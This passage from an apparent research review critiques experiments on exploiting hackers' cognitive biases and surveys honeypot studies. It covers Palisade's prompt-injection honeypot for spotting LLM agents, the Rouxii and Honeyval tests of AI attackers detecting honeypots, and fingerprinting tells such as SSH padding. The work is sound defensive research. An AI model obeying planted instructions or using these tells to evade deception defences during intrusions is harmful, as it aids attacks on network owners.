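The altered command was also meant to trigger the sunk cost fallacy. An attacker who has already logged in five times may log in a sixth time instead of giving up on the machine.

The researchers specified how careful and biased attackers would respond to the "-adm" accounts. Both find several accounts in the "sudo" group, whose members can normally run commands as an administrator on Linux. A careful attacker first checks what these accounts can do, finds that they have no special powers and looks for another way to gain control. A biased attacker trusts the names and the group membership and immediately tries to log in. GAMBiT's software counted login attempts as signs of bias and checks as signs of careful reasoning.

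However, the attacker whom the researchers call biased is using the base rate, not neglecting it, because members of the sudo group do have administrator powers on most Linux machines. Two of the checks that count as careful, the commands "id" and "groups", report only group membership, so they would support the false impression. A third, "sudo -l", would reveal the truth, but an ordinary user can normally run it only for their own account, so the attacker might have to log in to a fake account to check it.

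Beltz and colleagues recognize a similar problem with their measure of availability bias, which is whether attackers try accounts with names like "admin". They point out that real administrator accounts often have such names, so targeting them is rational.

The loss-aversion note has a different problem. Loss aversion could explain either choice, depending on whether the attacker is more afraid of losing time or of getting caught, so it is hard to test with this note. The note supposedly makes the slower attack feel like a loss of time, which pushes the attacker towards the risky login. But GAMBiT's software for inferring attackers' biases is based on the assumption that loss-averse attackers prefer actions with less risk of discovery.

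### What happened in the experiments

GAMBiT tested 61 people in three rounds. All had passed a skills test, and their scores placed them in an "expert" or an "open" division. Each person spent two eight-hour days attacking a separate copy of a network of 38 virtual machines, trying to get in and steal valuable data. The only complete route to the best-protected targets ran through 13 of the machines.

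The first round ran from July to September 2024 with 19 participants, and the network contained triggers. The second began in November with 20 participants and no triggers. The third ran in February and March 2025 with 22 participants, after the team had moved the triggers to places where attackers were more likely to find them. But *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 participants for the third round.

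Three results favor the triggers:

- Participants in the control group, which had no triggers, got further along the route than those in either trigger group (p = .0495).
- In the control group, an average of 67.8 percent of commands went to machines on the route, compared with 49.5 percent in the third round (p = .003).
- An intrusion detection system raised more alerts on one of the first machines when triggers were present (p = .038).

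One sentence in the paper reverses the second result, stating that the control group had the lower proportion. The averages and the statistical test both show the opposite, so the sentence is probably a slip.

The difference in commands is large. With standard deviations of 12.7 and 24.3 percentage points, d is about 0.95, more than IARPA requires even in the third phase. But the comparison included only 39 people, and with so few, d has to reach about 0.65 for a difference to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. If the true d were 0.3, IARPA's first target, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 15 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require around 175 people in each group.

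The size of the effect also depends on which commands are counted. The share of commands on the route fell by 27 percent, from 67.8 percent to 49.5 percent, while the share that went elsewhere rose by 57 percent, from 32.2 percent to 50.5 percent. A team required to show a 50 percent change could meet that target only with the second figure.

A more serious weakness is that Beltz and colleagues do not report assigning people to the second and third rounds at random, although the team recruited and screened for both rounds together. The rounds took place in different months, and people free for two days in November may differ from those free in March. Of the 64 people with a scheduled place, 22 did not complete the exercise, and the dropouts may have differed between rounds. Accounting for the skill divisions, as the analysis of commands does, removes only part of this uncertainty. Since everyone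 had their own copy of the network, the team could have run both versions in the same weeks and assigned people to them at random.

The researchers also ranked progress from 1 to 12, and most participants never got past rank 2, an early Linux machine. The difference in depth therefore depends heavily on the minority who went further, and with a p-value of .0495, a slight change in one person's progress could have made it non-significant.

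The machine where most people got stuck is on the route, so someone who spent both days attacking it without success would score 100 percent for commands on the route while making almost no progress. A lower score means that attackers spread their effort more widely, which may or may not have hindered them.

The command counts add further uncertainty because the researchers assigned each command to the machine the participant had most recently named. If a participant named a second machine and then went back to a window already open on the first, the next commands would wrongly count towards the second.

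### A bias or an ordinary lure

Even if the triggers did divert attackers, the attackers may not have been acting on a bias. Honeytokens rely on thieves to try passwords they find, and most will do so even without loss aversion.

The loss-aversion note seems to have caused the clearest diversion. The trigger group directed a larger share of its attack techniques at a machine called site-proxy than the control group did. Participants who found the note also used more techniques against site-proxy than everyone else (p = .02). But according to the paper, the note was on site-proxy, so anyone who found it had already reached that machine. This second comparison could therefore show a difference even if the note had no effect.

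Two other triggers had no clear effect in the tests that most directly checked the theory's predictions. If the "-adm" accounts exploited a bias, participants who found them should have interacted more with administrator accounts or taken longer to gain higher privileges, but the researchers found no significant difference in either. If the altered command made people persist, they should have tried to log in again more often, but the researchers saw no increase in attempts.

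Beltz and colleagues reply that several triggers sat on the same machine and could affect the same behavior, so their effects are difficult to separate. That is a reasonable explanation for the missing effects, and with so few participants a real effect could easily be missed. But the overlap also makes it hard to attribute the overall results to any particular bias. They also describe the "-adm" accounts as one of the most successful triggers, partly because participants spent a long time on them. The control group had no such accounts, so nobody knows whether its members spent that time more productively.

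The number of alerts also differed between triggers. In an analysis of the early Linux machine, the loss-aversion note was associated with the largest increase in alerts, about one standard deviation. The password-protected file was associated with a decrease of 0.85 standard deviations, possibly because guessing a file's password creates little network traffic. A trigger that wastes attackers' time may therefore make them harder to detect.

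An experiment could separate the effect of a bias from the effect of the bait itself by changing only the element meant to trigger the bias. Half the participants could find a note containing only login details, and the other half could find the same details with a warning that they are about to lose the access they have gained. If loss aversion matters, more people in the second group should use the login immediately. For the "-adm" accounts, the researchers could first show participants that most such accounts on this network have no special privileges. Participants who neglected this base rate would keep trying the accounts, while the others would stop.

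### Do attackers' ways of thinking predict what they do?

Kim and colleagues analyzed data from 33 GAMBiT participants, 17 from the control round and 16 from the third. Before the attack, participants completed questionnaires about their attitude to risk, their tendency to reflect, and their ability to resist being swayed by how a choice is worded, known as framing. The researchers compared the scores with the attack techniques that participants used.

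The triggers had no significant effect in this analysis (p = .189). But the statistical model allowed them only to raise or lower the use of all techniques by the same proportion, so it could not detect attackers switching from one technique to another, which is one of the triggers' intended effects.

Scores on all four questionnaires predicted which techniques people used. One of them, the Cognitive Reflection Test, uses questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. A score one standard deviation higher on this test was associated with 2.3 times as much movement from machine to machine, relative to general scanning. However, only 13 participants moved between machines at all.

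These results are also less certain than the paper suggests. The random variation in the counts was 3.64 times as large as the model assumes. Because the model underestimates how much the results could vary by chance, the tests are less cautious, although Kim and colleagues say the opposite. A rough correction is to divide each test statistic by 3.64 and compare the result with 19.7, the threshold for significance.

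| Questionnaire | Reported statistic | Corrected statistic | Above 19.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 198.92 | 54.6 | Yes |
| Resistance to positive framing | 122.76 | 33.7 | Yes |
| Resistance to negative framing | 48.42 | 13.3 | No |
| Willingness to take risks | 30.72 | 8.4 | No |

So people who reflect more may well attack differently. A defender could use this to predict an attacker's next step, but would first have to work out from security logs how reflective the attacker is. Planting a trigger also wouldn't necessarily change what the attacker does.

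### SRI's test of representativeness bias

SRI International tested a cognitive bias trigger at two hacking contests, at the Hack In The Box conference in Bangkok and the European Cybersecurity Challenge in Turin. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) focused on insensitivity to sample size, a form of representativeness bias in which people draw firm conclusions from too little data.

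In each of two challenges, participants had to break into a website with one vulnerable page and one harmless page. The trigger was a log file that mentioned the harmless page much more often. Each participant encountered the trigger in only one challenge, which differed between the two groups. This is a better design than GAMBiT's because each person took part in both conditions on the same day.

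In the first challenge, a harmless administration page appeared in half the log entries and the vulnerable upload page appeared in a tenth. Participants in the control condition had no log. In the second challenge, the harmless page, called "cat", appeared in 60 percent of the entries and the vulnerable page, called "dog", appeared in 30 percent. Neither page appeared in the control group's log. The second comparison is fairer because both groups had a log to read.

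Hitaj and colleagues found that the trigger made no significant difference to which page people tried first in either challenge at either conference. They found differences in how long people spent on each page only in the cat and dog challenge. In Bangkok, people who saw the trigger spent an average of 31.0 seconds on harmless pages, compared with 9.5 seconds for the control group (p = .016). In Turin, people who saw the trigger spent less time on vulnerable pages, at 5.7 seconds compared with 17.2 (p = .008).

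The paper therefore concludes that one of the two challenges worked. But only 16 people took part in the challenge in Bangkok, seven with the trigger and nine without. With that sample size and the paper's standard deviations, the difference would give a p-value of about .2. The much lower published value suggests that the researchers counted each visit to a page as an independent observation, which overstates the evidence.

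Two conferences, two challenges and two kinds of page also allow eight comparisons of time, and neither result is statistically significant after the simplest adjustment for that many tests. The effect in Bangkok was only 21 seconds in a contest of about two hours. Hitaj and colleagues argue that a similar effect could keep an attacker in a honeypot for longer, which is possible but would need its own test.

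They call their results counterintuitive and ask for more research. In their discussion, they describe the attraction to the harmless page as the opposite of what they expected, although their hypothesis predicted it.

As in GAMBiT, participants may have had a sensible reason to follow the lure, since a page that produces many errors might well have a flaw. The experiment also didn't vary the sample size. To test whether attackers ignore it, researchers could show some people a log in which 6 of 10 entries mention the cat page and others a log in which 600 of 1,000 do. If attackers ignore sample size, the two groups would be equally confident.

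SRI has since collected enough data for a stronger test. According to SRI's *ASCEND*, 327 people from 59 countries have taken part in its contests, including 187 in online games that lasted 11 hours. Those games also had challenges on loss aversion, confirmation bias and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences someone's estimate.

### From questionnaires to experienced attackers

Among the other three teams, Charles River Analytics gave 34 people two one-hour tasks, which IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* describes. One task threatened participants with a loss of resources, and the other included vulnerabilities that looked out of place. Another team, evidently GrammaTech, used funfair games to measure effects such as the tendency to keep trying after a near miss, then gave some of the same people a hacking exercise. If a person showed the same bias in both, that would be better evidence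 of the bias than either test alone.

Peraton's team moved from simple choices towards realistic attacks in three steps. In 2024 it asked 420 people with some knowledge of computer security to make short, separate decisions (Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025, *General Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)*). It then put similar decisions into six attack stories for 111 experts (Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Situated Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)*). In July and August 2025 it tested biases and triggers in a simulated network (Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues, *On-Range Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)*).

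In GAMBiT's data paper, Beltz and colleagues report that 81 percent of the biases Peraton's team observed in traditional tasks also appeared in cyber tasks. This supports the view that knowing about computers doesn't make people immune to these biases. Cleotilde Gonzalez, who works on the project at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further, saying in the university's *Leveraging Human Psychology to Thwart Cyber Attacks* that the team is showing that basic biases exist "in real-world, complex situations".

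Written choices are weak evidence for that larger claim, because someone answering a question about a fictional attack can't run a command to check their guess, while a real attacker often can. A bias that affects a first guess may make little difference if checking it takes ten seconds.

GAMBiT gives mixed evidence about whether an attacker's skill matters. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the expert and open divisions on any of the four questionnaires, so better hackers may be no less prone to bias. But the experts got further into the network, and the difference in commands between the trigger and control groups depended on the division. A trigger that works on average may therefore work less well on skilled attackers, whom companies have most reason to fear.

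Experience with a particular decision may matter more than general skill. In an experiment published in 2003, the economist John List gave people at a sports-card market one of two items and offered to swap it for the other. Ordinary visitors usually kept what they had, a common sign of loss aversion, but professional dealers were much more willing to trade. Attackers who deal with stolen passwords every day may similarly have learned when to trust them.

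GAMBiT and SRI mainly tested people who had not encountered the triggers before. However, Beltz and colleagues show one GAMBiT participant who interacted with triggers more often towards the end of the 16 hours. They suggest that time pressure, frustration and fatigue may have made this person more vulnerable, but also that the person may not have found the triggers until then.

An attacker can also learn to avoid a trigger without becoming less biased. Someone who works out which command closes the session can stop using it. After finding several powerless "-adm" accounts, an attacker has good reason to distrust the next one. Researchers could test this by inviting the same people back several times and giving them both familiar triggers and new ones aimed at the same bias. If only the familiar ones stopped working, defenders could still exploit the bias but would have to keep inventing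 new triggers.

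## What research honeynets have observed about real attackers

Research honeynets record real intruders, who choose their own targets and usually don't know that anyone is studying them. Participants in the Tularosa, GAMBiT and SRI experiments, by contrast, had agreed to take part and risked nothing by attacking. But with honeynets, researchers rarely learn who an intruder is, or even whether a session involves a person.

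### From one intruder to 221 honeypots

*An Evening with Berferd* (Cheswick, 1992) describes an intruder who tried to use a famous flaw in a mail program at Bell Laboratories. Cheswick sent the intruder a fake password file. He and his colleagues then watched the intruder in a "chroot jail", where programs treat one folder as if it were the whole disk. They wanted to trace him and learn his techniques, and they concluded that he had a lot of time and persistence. Although they spent months on this work, a single intruder could not show how attackers typically behave.

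The Honeynet Project, which Spitzner and other volunteers started in 1999, turned such improvised traps into a repeatable method. Its members required operators to limit the harm an intruder could do to others and to secretly record what the intruder did.

A modern honeynet can meet both requirements with few resources by imitating a machine. *Attacks Come to Those Who Wait* (Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) studies a network of 221 identical honeypots in 55 countries, run by the non-profit Global Cyber Alliance. Many of them are on home internet connections. Each runs a version of Cowrie, a free program that imitates a Linux machine accepting logins over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a computer remotely.

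An intruder can log in to the administrator account, "root", with any password except "root". Cowrie gives plausible answers to common commands and only records the others. It logs the intruder's address, attempted passwords and every command. If a command creates or changes a file, it also stores a hash that identifies the contents. When the session ends, the honeypot sends the record to a central database. Merit Network, a non-profit network operator in Michigan, also collects its honeypots' records centrally, according to *Characterizing Large-Scale Adversarial Activities Through Large-Scale Honey-Nets* (2025).

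Between December 2021 and August 2024, the Global Cyber Alliance's network recorded 546 million SSH sessions, or about 2,500 per honeypot per day. At that rate, the pump company's fake backup server would send the administrator an alarm every 35 seconds, and the administrator would learn nothing about the company's own security. A production decoy needs to raise one alarm that someone acts on, and the administrator can then shut the intruder out immediately. The operator of a research honeynet wants intruders to get in and keep working, and the records are useful only if someone analyzes them.

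### What intruders do after logging in

Munteanu and colleagues divided the 546 million sessions by how far the intruder got.

| What the intruder did | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connected without trying a password | 45 million | 8% |
| Tried to log in but failed | 258 million | 47% |
| Logged in but gave no commands | 80 million | 15% |
| Logged in and gave at least one command | 163 million | 30% |

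The share of successful logins is a poor guide to how often logins succeed on real machines, because the honeypot's own rules determine which passwords work. Intruders' actions after logging in are more informative. In 94 million of the sessions with commands, intruders only gathered information, for example by checking what kind of processor the machine had. In 54 million they added, changed or deleted files without running any, and in 15 million they tried to run a file.

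Nearly all of this activity was repetitive. The researchers wrote rules for 58 patterns of commands, 44 of them tied to a particular bot (an automated attack program) or wave of attacks. The rules covered more than 99 percent of the sessions with commands.

In *Ghost Without Shell*, Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026) found that intruders rarely open a command line and type after logging in, contrary to a common assumption. Over 15 days, their 11 honeypots recorded 177,622 sessions with a successful login. Of these, 99.23 percent were non-interactive, meaning that the intruder's software made its requests without opening a command line. Only 0.10 percent, fewer than 200 sessions, were interactive. The researchers found the same pattern in an independent set of honeypot data.

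A non-interactive session isn't necessarily fully automated, since a person can run a script and read the results later. But a confusing reply or a tempting note can influence intruders only if they see it. In almost all of these sessions, the bias triggers that IARPA's teams built would have had no one to influence, at least while the session lasted.

Short sessions also suggest automation, although data cleaning can exaggerate the pattern. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) reports a median session of 3.6 seconds, but that figure excludes sessions longer than 9.5 seconds, which are the most likely to involve a person.

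Very few attackers may also be behind this huge number of sessions. In the data from Munteanu and colleagues, one bot produced more than 80 percent of the 94 million sessions in which the attacker only looked around. Another bot, which they call "mdrfckr" after a label it leaves behind, produced more than 46 million sessions from 270,000 addresses. Together, the two bots account for about three quarters of all sessions with commands.

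Sessions in which attackers only looked around became more common from early 2023, but one bot ran most of them, so the increase could largely reflect one operator's decisions. This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, in which the researchers suggest that attackers increasingly explore a system before doing anything risky.

Some bots seem to inspect a machine and act on what they find. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which collects reports from volunteers' honeypots, described a bot that logged in on June 27, surveyed the hardware and left without installing anything. The contributor thinks it was checking whether the machine was powerful enough to mine cryptocurrency, which is plausible. Such a check needs only a few fixed rules about hardware.

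### Tracking botnets

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under common control. Mirai, one of the best known, spreads by trying factory-set passwords on cameras, home routers and similar devices. Because its source code is public, many groups run their own versions.

Researchers often identify malware by looking up its hash in shared databases, but changing a single bit of a file changes the hash. Of the 16,257 different files that intruders loaded onto the honeypots, Munteanu and colleagues could identify fewer than 700 this way. They therefore also grouped sessions by their commands, counting how many words would have to change to turn one session into another. For example, "mkdir /tmp" and "cd /tmp" differ by one word. A bot that changes its files but runs the same commands will stay in the same group.

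The method produced 90 groups. The researchers could link five of them to known malware families, and these five covered over 90 percent of the sessions that involved files. One group showed Mirai activity rising again in 2024, which agreed with separate measurements of Mirai's scanning.

Passwords can also link attacks. Use of the default passwords for two kinds of TV box rose and fell together in the logs, and the few files from those sessions that databases recognized were all versions of Mirai. On December 8, 2022, intruders began using the password "3245gs5662d34". They logged in more than 24 million times and never gave a command. Of the addresses involved, 99.4 percent also belonged to the mdrfckr bot, so the two attacks probably had the same operator or shared hijacked machines.

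On the same date, some mdrfckr sessions began deleting two scripts that a rival botnet uses to block other attackers from the machines it controls. The researchers could infer the purpose from the commands, but they still don't know who runs mdrfckr. Earlier reports link it to a criminal group called Outlaw.

### Warning banners tested on real intruders

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon et al., 2014) reports two randomized experiments with honeypots. Only some of the computers showed a warning banner after an intruder broke in. In the first experiment, the researchers put 86 vulnerable computers online and recorded 1,058 incidents. In the second, they put 502 online and recorded 3,768 incidents.

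The banner significantly shortened intruders' stays, but it did not make them leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders continue but try to limit their risk. The banner shortened repeat break-ins less on computers with fast connections, perhaps because intruders had more use for those computers.

A statistically significant effect can be small. With 3,768 independent incidents, a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation would usually be significant. A shorter stay also may not help the victim much, since an intruder can copy a password file in seconds.

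Two later experiments tested whether warning banners affected the commands intruders typed. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2015), Wilson, Maimon and colleagues displayed a message about surveillance on randomly chosen computers at a large public university. Intruders who saw it were less likely to enter commands, but on first visits this effect appeared only in longer incidents. *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Testa, Maimon and colleagues varied both the banner and the intruder's level of access. The banner discouraged intruders with ordinary accounts from entering certain commands but had no clear effect on those with administrator access.

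The same research group was involved in all of these experiments, which extend the original study but do not repeat it exactly. Their results consistently show that a warning can influence some intruders, but the effect seems to depend on how much the intruder stands to gain from the machine.

Field experiments like these complement the laboratory studies. Tularosa's participants could ignore a warning because nobody would prosecute them, whereas an intruder in a honeypot has committed a real offense and may take a threat seriously. But the Tularosa researchers knew their participants' profession and could ask what they had believed, while Maimon's group had to infer everything from logs.

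Researchers also can't tell from the logs whether the banner worked by frightening people. A script written to handle a particular reply may stop early when it receives a paragraph of legal text. To rule this out, researchers could show the control group a harmless message of the same length. Automated sessions could also hide a strong effect on people. Suppose a warning halves the time people stay but has no effect on programs. If people account for a tenth of the incidents and all stays are otherwise equally long, the average stay falls by only 5 percent.

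### Looking for AI agents among the attackers

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools and acts over many steps with little human direction. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research looked for such agents among ordinary intruders. They ran adapted Cowrie honeypots on ten internet addresses. To attract visitors, they gave the honeypots names that suggested government systems and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

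Researchers hid instructions in the honeypot's login message, files and replies to commands. This technique, prompt injection, works because language models tend to follow instructions in the text they read. One hidden instruction was to enter a secret command that included the name of the first US president. A conventional script would ignore it because it cannot interpret English.

A person could follow the instructions too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read, think and type. They counted an intruder as a potential agent if it followed the instructions and as a confirmed agent if it also replied quickly. One intruder followed the instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, which suggested a person.

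Palisade Research's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential agents in about three months. By December 2025 the project's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

These are minimum counts, because an agent that ignores the planted instructions looks like any other bot, and one that reasons at length before each command may fail the speed test. If only a tenth of agents followed the instructions, the 14 detections would imply about 140 agent sessions, still fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. So even if the test missed most agents, they were probably rare in mass attacks on SSH up to the end of 2025.

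The count is much weaker evidence about targeted attacks or about attacks in 2026. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Reworr's own account of the project, acknowledges that more advanced agents may go after valuable systems and leave ordinary honeypots alone. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks could identify the attacker's AI model and agent software only because the attacker had accidentally exposed log and configuration files.

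Models have also become better at rejecting planted instructions, so a low count could mean that agents are rare or that the trap no longer works. Pasquini and colleagues propose fake services that withhold a credential until the visitor supplies some text, such as a description of a change to a system. The wording helps identify which model wrote the text, though the researchers have so far tested this only on agents they ran themselves.

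### Who is missing from the data

Honeypots open to the internet mostly attract attackers who try every address. A spy who wants one company's drawings has no reason to visit these honeypots. An attacker who knows of an unpublished software flaw has good reason not to use it where a researcher might record it. Some intruders also check for honeypots and leave when they recognize one.

A honeynet can give a very incomplete picture of which machines attackers control. In *Catch-22*, Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2025) searched the internet for machines on which attackers had installed one of 52 known SSH keys, which let the attackers return without a password. They found more than 21,700, but only 24 of these had attacked a large honeypot network they checked, and two more had stored malware used in attacks on it. The honeypots did not necessarily miss attacks from the other machines,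 many of which may never have attacked anyone. The researchers also found that honeypot data exaggerated some attackers' activity and understated that of others, including some groups with suspected links to governments.

A honeypot's design also limits what it can record. Intruders tried to run a file in 15 million sessions on the Global Cyber Alliance's honeypots, but in about 12 million of those sessions the honeypots had no copy of the file. The intruders had probably tried to send it by a method that Cowrie does not imitate. *OllamaDrama* observed intruders planting malicious code in AI model files. It observed none moving on to other machines, but its honeypot was not built to allow that.

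A honeypot can harm others even if the intruder never controls a real machine. Cowrie actually downloads files from the internet when an intruder requests them, so that researchers can study the malware. In early 2024, an attacker used this feature from four addresses at a Russian hosting company to send about 20 million web requests through 180 of the 221 honeypots. Most of the targets were Russian and Ukrainian websites, and Munteanu and colleagues suspect that the attacker was trying to overload the sites or break into accounts with stolen cookies. Operators could block such requests, but they would then collect fewer malware samples.

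### What defenders have done with the findings

Researchers run honeypots in the hope that attackers will reveal new techniques and defenders will then develop countermeasures (Vetterl, Clayton and Walden, 2019, *Counting Outdated Honeypots*). Much of the resulting advice is ordinary hardening. After one honeypot received over 20 million password guesses in nearly 100 days, a report from the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) recommended disabling remote login for "root", requiring a second proof of identity and using keys instead of passwords. This advice is good against any attacker, and an administrator could have followed it without any honeypot data.

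The data are more useful when they identify something specific to block or repair. Defenders can block the servers from which bots download malware, and long-term observation helps them decide when to lift a block. In the Global Cyber Alliance's data, about a quarter of these servers' addresses reappeared after at least six months, so a blocklist that removes addresses after a few weeks without activity would often remove them too soon.

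*Catch-22* searched for SSH servers on which attackers had installed their own keys. Many SSH servers respond differently to a key that is installed on them, even if the person offering it cannot complete the login, so the researchers could detect the attackers' keys without entering anyone's machine. They used newly created keys to exclude servers that respond to every key in the same way. With help from Germany's national cybersecurity agency and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, they notified the owners of compromised machines, and they now repeat the scans regularly. The security company Bitdefender supplied the 52 attacker keys, which it had found through malware analysis and incident investigations as well as honeypots.

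## Measurement studies of honeypot fingerprinting

Some attackers may be missing from honeynet data because they recognized the honeypots and left. An attacker can recognize a honeypot program from a single exchange in which it behaves differently from the software it imitates. Researchers have searched the whole internet for honeypots to test how easy they are to recognize.

### Why imitation leaks

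Two programs can follow the same standard and still behave differently, because standards leave many details open. Vetterl and Clayton's *Bitter Harvest* gives an example from SSH, in which the sender pads each message to the right length. The standard recommends random padding, and the programming library behind the honeypots Kippo and Cowrie used it. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH server, pads its opening message with zeros because random padding adds no security there. An attacker could recognize the honeypots because they followed the standard more closely than OpenSSH did. Cowrie's developer has since switched to zeros.

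Timing can also reveal a honeypot, since one that records everything may take longer to carry out a command. Fixed content is even easier to check. Conpot, a free program that imitates industrial controllers, comes with a preset serial number, so all installations that leave it unchanged share the same one.

A honeypot can imitate a protocol perfectly and still look wrong because the rest of the system is implausible. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypots that use language models, mentions fake household devices that appear to run several databases at once, and machines with none of the clutter that people leave when they use a computer.

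### Scanning the internet for honeypots

Vetterl and Clayton searched systematically for differences between the replies of honeypots and real servers. For SSH, they sent about 11 million variations of an opening exchange to both in a laboratory and scored how similar the replies were. They did the same for web servers and for Telnet, an older way to control a computer remotely. For each protocol, they then sent the variation that best distinguished the programs to every machine that responded to a scan of 3.3 billion addresses.

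"Bitter Harvest" reports finding 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds, counting Cowrie's SSH and Telnet versions separately. It also reports that its SSH test can miss as few as 1.8 percent of honeypots while wrongly flagging the same percentage of other machines. There is no public list of honeypots to check against, so the paper measures these errors against its own stricter classification.

Vetterl and Clayton report that 27 percent of the 2,779 SSH honeypots had not been updated for 31 months. These 758 honeypots all ran Kippo, whose author had stopped developing it in 2015. Attackers could still recognize 546 of them by a method published 44 months earlier.

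Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2023), in *Gotta catch ’em all*, tried to reduce false identifications by labelling a machine a honeypot only if every relevant check agreed. Over six months they scanned 2.9 billion addresses and found 21,855 honeypots. That is nearly three times Vetterl and Clayton's total, but about 7,500 of the 21,855 ran Amun, a program the earlier study did not look for.

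About 98 percent of the honeypots that Srinivasa and colleagues found still had their default settings. That figure may not hold for all honeypots, because several of the checks look for default content and so were more likely to miss honeypots whose operators had changed it. The study also left out high-interaction honeypots, which are much harder to identify from outside.

An attacker may not need to examine a machine's replies to suspect that it is a honeypot. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) studied about 150,000 machines that appeared to be industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power grids. They suspected that 15 percent were honeypots in April 2024 and 25 percent in January 2025. *Rouxii*, a later study of AI attackers, summarizes this finding as about one in five machines being honeypots or otherwise anomalous.

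These shares depend on what counts as suspicious. Mladenov and colleagues had high confidence that a machine was a honeypot when it matched a known honeypot's signature. They had medium confidence when it was in a commercial data center, where a real factory controller has no reason to be, or when it offered more than 30 services. Weaker signs gave low confidence. Counting only the high and medium categories lowers the shares to about 10 and 17 percent. For one rare industrial protocol, though, 476 of the 517 machines were suspected honeypots.

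The location and the number of services were surprisingly informative. Mladenov and colleagues identified 1,612 fake fuel-tank gauges by flaws in their replies, but these two signs, together with other general ones, would have exposed 99.8 percent of them even if the replies had been correct. The figure may be lower for well-run honeypots, because an operator careful enough to correct the replies might also have chosen a more plausible location.

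### AI attackers that know the signs

An attacker who notices a difference between a honeypot and a real service must also know what it means. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested whether three openly available language models could interpret such differences. Software scanned small test networks, and the models chose further checks to run and judged whether each service was real or fake. In half of the runs, the models also received an explanation of known honeypot signs and a rule for classifying the evidence.

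The models identified 979 of 1,008 honeypots (97 percent) with this help and 189 (19 percent) without it. The scans found at least one relevant sign in more than 99 percent of cases in both groups, so the models without help usually missed honeypots despite having evidence of them.

The informed models were told the signs of a honeypot and how to use them. This is much more than a new framing, although Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the gap to "framing, not evidence". The experiment therefore shows that published knowledge about honeypots is easy to give to an AI attacker, but not that a general hint to be suspicious would work nearly as well.

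The headline figures also overstate how well the models could tell real services from fake ones. Of the 1,008 honeypot services, 864 belonged to imitations of industrial equipment. The test networks contained no real industrial equipment, so a model could have scored perfectly on those 864 by labeling every industrial service a honeypot.

The SSH results are a fairer test because the networks included both real and fake SSH servers. The models identified 98 of 144 SSH honeypots (68 percent) without the extra knowledge and 141 (98 percent) with it. False alarms on real servers fell from seven to one. One model identified all 48 of its SSH honeypots without the extra knowledge and raised no false alarms. The extra knowledge seems to matter most for protocols that a model has rarely encountered.

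Attackers can also turn on a honeypot they have recognized, by disabling it or feeding its operator false data.

### More convincing fakes

Using real software is the most direct way to avoid imitation errors. Vetterl and Clayton recommend this and have built a modified OpenSSH server that handles the SSH protocol while Cowrie imitates the rest of the machine. A high-interaction honeypot uses real software throughout.

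The restrictions that keep an intruder from attacking other machines can also reveal a honeypot. Srinivasa and colleagues describe a 2010 proposal that relies on honeypot operators being unable to let their machines take part in attacks. A botnet's controller could check whether a newly captured machine sends hostile traffic and abandon it if it doesn't. Making the honeypot more realistic wouldn't prevent this, because the operator blocks the traffic on purpose.

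Some newer honeypots use a language model to write their replies, so the operator can offer varied responses without exposing a real system. Deutsche Telekom includes two such honeypots in its T-Pot collection. Galah answers web requests, and Beelzebub imitates SSH and other protocols. The company says the effort and risks of traditional high-interaction honeypots are now "a thing of the past", but gives no measurements.

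Bridges and colleagues found that honeypots built on language models have brought only incremental progress when used on the internet. Most visitors are simple bots, for which a language model is needlessly expensive, and a skilled person can still recognize the honeypot. They suggest that these honeypots are best suited to AI agents, which are more adaptable than bots but may be easier to keep occupied than experts.

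*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested this suggestion by using five language models to imitate 16 web applications and sending four AI attackers against them. Each attacker had a specific goal, such as deleting a database table, and could leave if it concluded that the application was a honeypot.

The attackers made an average of 78.5 requests to the language-model honeypots, compared with 30.7 to simple rule-based honeypots. They recognized the language-model honeypots 24 percent of the time on average and the simple ones far more often. Running an attacker cost an average of 3.5 times as much as running the honeypot.

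These gains are substantial, but the alternative was weak because the researchers wrote the simple honeypots themselves for the comparison. An existing product, Trapster, did much worse than their own language-model honeypots. One attacker recognized Trapster's AI version 99 percent of the time, partly because the product passes only the requested web address to its language model. The attackers also had no real system to attack instead, so the test measured how long a honeypot can occupy them but not whether occupying them protects real systems.

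Slow replies are an obvious new sign. The typical delay ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, depending on the model. Attackers mentioned delays when they explained why they had become suspicious, and also replies that contradicted earlier ones. Speeding up the honeypot did not solve the problem:

| Honeypot | Typical delay | Recognized by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 seconds | 38% |
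| DiffusionGemma, a faster model | 0.6 seconds | 50% |
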